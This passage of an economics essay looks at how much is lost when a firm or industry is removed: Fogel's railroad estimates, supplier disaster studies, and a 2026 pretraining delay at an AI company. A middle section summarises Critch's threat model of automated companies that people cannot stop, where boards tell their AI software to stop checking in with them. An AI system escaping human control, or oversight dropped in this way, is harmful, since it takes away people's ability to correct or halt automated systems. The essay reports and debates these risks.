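Economic historians have studied the hypothetical removal of a whole industry. Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) estimated what the United States would have lost in 1890 without railroads, which many people once thought had been indispensable to the country's growth.

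Fogel's comparison removes all the railroad companies jointly but leaves the rivers, canals and wagons. He calculated the "social saving", the extra cost of moving the year's agricultural goods by water and wagon instead of by rail, at about 2.7% of gross national product. He also considered replacements that never existed, including about 5,000 miles of canals that people might have dug if there had been no railroads. These are like the thermostat the tenant would have bought the next morning, except that the canals would have taken years to dig.

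Fogel's method held the pattern of farming and shipping largely fixed. In a well-functioning economy, this should overstate the loss, because farmers could save money by shipping less or farming nearer to water.

Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck (2016) revisited the question. To account for changes in trade among all the counties, they measured how cheaply each county could reach the others as markets. A railroad can change the price of land in a county it never enters, because it changes whom that county sells to and competes with. They estimated that removing all the railroads in 1890 would have reduced the value of agricultural land by 60%, and that Fogel's canals would have made up only a small part of the loss.

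The 60% fall in land value looks much larger than Fogel's 2.7% mostly because the two figures have different denominators. Fogel's figure is a share of national product, and by that measure the lost land value is worth about 3.2% a year.

Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg's study of manufacturing, *Growth Off the Rails* (2024), gave a much larger estimate, that aggregate productivity in the United States would have been roughly a quarter lower in 1890 without the railroads. In the six-bakery town, the last loaf costs as much as the bread a rival could supply in its place, so nobody gains from making one bakery a little bigger. But suppose factories are too small, perhaps because their owners can't borrow enough, and another £100 of labour and materials would produce £120 of goods. Anything that helps the factories expand then brings a gain of £20 for each extra £100 of inputs, and that gain is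 lost if the help is removed.

| Estimate | What could change when the railroads went | Loss in 1890 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fogel | Mainly the means of transport | About 2.7% of national product |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Trade among counties and the value of farmland | 60% of farmland value, or about 3.2% of national product a year |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Also how much labour, capital and material manufacturers used, at factories that were too small | Roughly a quarter of productivity |

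In the last estimate, letting more things adjust made the loss larger, although it normally makes a loss smaller because people can find ways round it. Some of the adjustments did further damage, because as factories shrank, the economy lost production that had been worth more than it cost. How much it lost depends on where the workers and materials would have gone. If they had found equally valuable uses elsewhere in the country, much of the missing £20 would have been made up there.

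A backup can fully replace a service and still leave a loss elsewhere. Canals might have carried all the same wheat, and a test that measured only the amount of wheat carried would have shown no difference.

### Suppliers hit by disasters

Nobody could check these figures by removing the railroads, but natural disasters do temporarily remove particular firms, usually for reasons unrelated to how well the firms were doing. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (2016), Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat followed listed American companies whose suppliers were in areas struck by major disasters.

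The customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, which should not have happened if other suppliers could step in at once. Barrot and Sauvagnat estimated that each dollar of sales a supplier lost led to about $2.40 of lost sales at its customers. A missing part can hold up a product worth many times as much, as when a car maker can't sell cars because it has no steering wheels.

The losses were concentrated among customers of suppliers that made specialized products. Barrot and Sauvagnat identified these suppliers by whether they sold differentiated goods, spent heavily on research or held many patents. A manufacturer that loses its supplier of standard steel can buy the same steel from another mill, but if it loses the only maker of a component designed for its own machines, it may have to wait for that supplier to recover from the flood.

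The customers' other suppliers also lost sales, although no disaster had hit them. They made different parts for the same products, and a car maker with no steering wheels buys fewer seats. Removing one firm can therefore increase some firms' sales and reduce others', and an investigator who looked only for replacements would miss the reductions.

Disasters are an imperfect test of what happens when a firm closes for good. A customer that expects its supplier to reopen in a few months has little reason to pay for a redesign or train a new supplier. It would have more reason to do so if the closure were permanent, so the long-run loss might be smaller than the disasters suggest.

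### The walk to the restaurant

In the examples so far, we would welcome the replacements. Andrew Critch is more worried about harmful results that are hard to prevent because anyone might cause them. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is mainly about how AI could lead to human extinction, but it begins with a group of people walking to a restaurant.

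If something distracts one of the walkers, the rest carry on and the straggler hurries to catch up. The people in front choose the route, but who is in front may change several times. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to continue after a disturbance and doesn't depend much on who does what. Talking the whole group out of going to the restaurant is sometimes easier than keeping one person away. Like the biosphere in Altair's account, the walk has no single place where the optimizer is located.

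Critch suggests that a control loop probably keeps such a process going, and that in an economy the loop is competitive pressure to produce. Critch illustrates this with several versions of one story. In the first, companies automate their managers and then their engineers, and stop using banks. In another, the engineers go first. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up with their customers. All the versions end with a network of automated companies that people depend on and can't stop. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would not be enough to prevent such an outcome, and might be harder than changing the structure of society. Critch still wants interventions on both individual systems and social structure, and warns against treating these processes as agents.

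The competitive pressure in the stories pushes only towards faster production, so it is more like the gravity acting on Flint's ball than like a thermostat. The market that supplies a town with bread, by contrast, pushes back in both directions, because a shortage raises the price and a glut lowers it.

The stories also aren't evidence of how quickly a rival would replace a missing company, since Critch wrote them to show what such a process would look like. In the discussion that followed, critics asked why companies would end up producing for the sake of production if their software really served their shareholders. Competition may force every company to produce efficiently, but it doesn't determine what the owners do with the proceeds. And software that ran a company on its owners' behalf could warn the board that things were going wrong.

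Critch answered that a board might tell the software to stop checking in because the checks slowed the company down. Every board might wish the others would keep the checks, but none would keep them alone. On this account, bargaining between companies fails, and this could happen even if each company's software did roughly what its board asked.

Both sides expected competition to make firms produce and invest a great deal, but they disagreed about how far a firm falls behind if it also pursues other aims. Suppose two firms start at the same size and earn 10% a year on their assets. One reinvests all its earnings, while the other spends 1% of its earnings on other aims and reinvests the rest. After 50 years, the first firm is less than 5% larger. If the second firm spends 10% of its earnings on other aims, the first is about 58% larger.

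If pursuing other aims puts a firm at so small a disadvantage, many kinds of firm can survive competition, and a careful company might replace a reckless one that closed. The critics can therefore agree that a rival would step in and still hold that stopping one company changes something. Critch accepts that the disadvantage is tiny in the long run, but expects it to matter much more early on, when several powerful systems are developing quickly. In that case, most of the firms left to replace the closed one would also be reckless.

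### A six-week delay

In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the early stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

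The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects less from the delay. Eli Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in the group's modelling, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

This doesn't measure how replaceable Anthropic is, because a rival can absorb a delay only to the extent that it is close behind. Suppose the delay sets the leading company back by *d* days, and the next company is *g* days behind it and doesn't change its pace. The first dangerous model then arrives later by whichever of *d* and *g* is smaller. If the leader really loses 42 days, that model arrives 42 days later if the lead was 60 days, but only three days later if the lead was three days.

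But the six weeks probably set Anthropic back by far less than 42 days. Lifland notes, in giving the estimate, that the company delayed one training run while its research continued. Researchers can spend the time improving the methods for that run or doing other work they would have had to do anyway. If *d* is only three days, the result is three days even if Anthropic has no rivals.

Estimates for a different restriction also suggest that the delay's narrow scope matters a lot. Anthropic has said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. If this rule applied throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 14-day wait has a larger effect than a six-week delay because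 it applies to each new model.

When a waiting period stops a company from using a new model, its existing model can serve as a replacement, even if no rival does anything. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate when AI would become far more capable than people. A 14-day wait delayed this by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. They explain that the delays aren't longer because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

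Narrow scope therefore seems to be most of the explanation, and could be all of it. But we can't separate the effect of scope from the effect of rivals using only the figure of 2 to 3 days. The comparison with the waiting period is fair only if rivals behave the same way in both calculations, since rivals that adopted the same rule would absorb less of the delay.

It may not be possible to divide the explanation cleanly between the rivals and the delay's narrow scope. If *d* and *g* are both three days, removing the rivals leaves the delay at three days, and so does halting all of the leader's research. Only doing both would lengthen it. To test this, forecasters could run the model four times, using the actual delay and a complete halt, each with and without rivals. If the actual delay still came to about three days without rivals, its narrow scope would be enough to explain the result.

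A commenter under StanislavKrym's post raised another possibility, that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Then *d* would be close to zero, because nothing had really stopped. But a small delay doesn't mean the decision failed. Its main stated purpose was to give Anthropic time to improve its security and the alignment of its models, and the number of days it delays dangerous capabilities doesn't measure either.

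### Rivals that follow instead of filling the gap

The calculation with *d* and *g* assumes that the next company continues at the same pace. It might instead speed up, much as some animals make more of a related protein when a gene fails. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is close to what Critch expected.

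But a rival might also slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can spread caution as well as speed. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's account of Anthropic's own influence, so it is not strong evidence. A company also sacrifices much less by adopting a practice that attracts staff than by giving up a lead.

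The post *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* imagines a three-month pause that outsiders could verify, and predicts that it would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow. It says other companies might not follow, but probably couldn't catch up much in three months. One commenter thought such a pause would be irreversible and very unlikely to spread. Another thought Anthropic would have more influence if it kept gaining customers and advising governments.

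Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause that ends if it does not lead others to pause. This would limit the harm from guessing wrong about rivals. It would also be a removal test, which is rarely possible in markets. The company would stop, watch what its competitors did, and start again if they had taken its place. Irving admits that this evidence would be more ambiguous than what companies usually act on.

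Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. Such an agreement would amount to joint removal, which is the only reliable method if every rival would otherwise carry on as before, but is more than is necessary if some of them would slow down too.

### How fast, how dear and how similar

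We can settle most of this for a particular market by measuring how long the replacement takes to arrive and how much worse it is than the original. In the town with four bakeries, suppose the new bakery opens after 90 days and spends 20p more on each loaf than the old one did. The town loses £50 a day for the first 90 days and then £5 a day for as long as the higher cost lasts. By the end of the first year it has lost £4,500 from the wait and £1,375 from the extra cost. If the higher cost continues, the loss from it will match the loss from the wait about two and a half years after the new bakery opens. A quick but expensive replacement can therefore be worse than a slow one that is just as good as the original.

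The speed and the cost are fairly easy to observe. Before any bakery closes, an investigator can ask how many more loaves the others could bake with the ovens they have, and how long it takes to get premises and a licence. After a closure, sales and price records show how quickly the gap was filled. Closures caused by a fire or an owner's illness are better evidence than bankruptcies, because a bakery often goes bankrupt after its rivals have taken most of its customers. Its closure then seems to make no difference because much of the replacement happened earlier.

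Similarity is harder to judge because it depends on what the buyers need. If the old bakery was the only one that made gluten-free bread, the town's total sales might recover in a week while a few households still had no bread they could eat. The customers with specialized suppliers in Barrot and Sauvagnat's study were in this position. Likewise, whether the next AI company counts as a replacement depends on whether it would build a model with the same dangers and guard it equally well, and on how many days behind it is.

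These measurements also help decide which rivals belong in the system. A council deciding whether to rescue one bakery should consider the loss of that bakery alone, with the others free to respond. It should consider the loss of all of them only to learn what baking as a whole does for the town, and then it should also exclude anyone who would open a new bakery in the period it cares about. That period depends on how long people can go without the product. A café that can serve something else until spring may be able to rely on a bakery that opens then, but a hospital can't rely on a supplier that needs until spring to start making oxygen.
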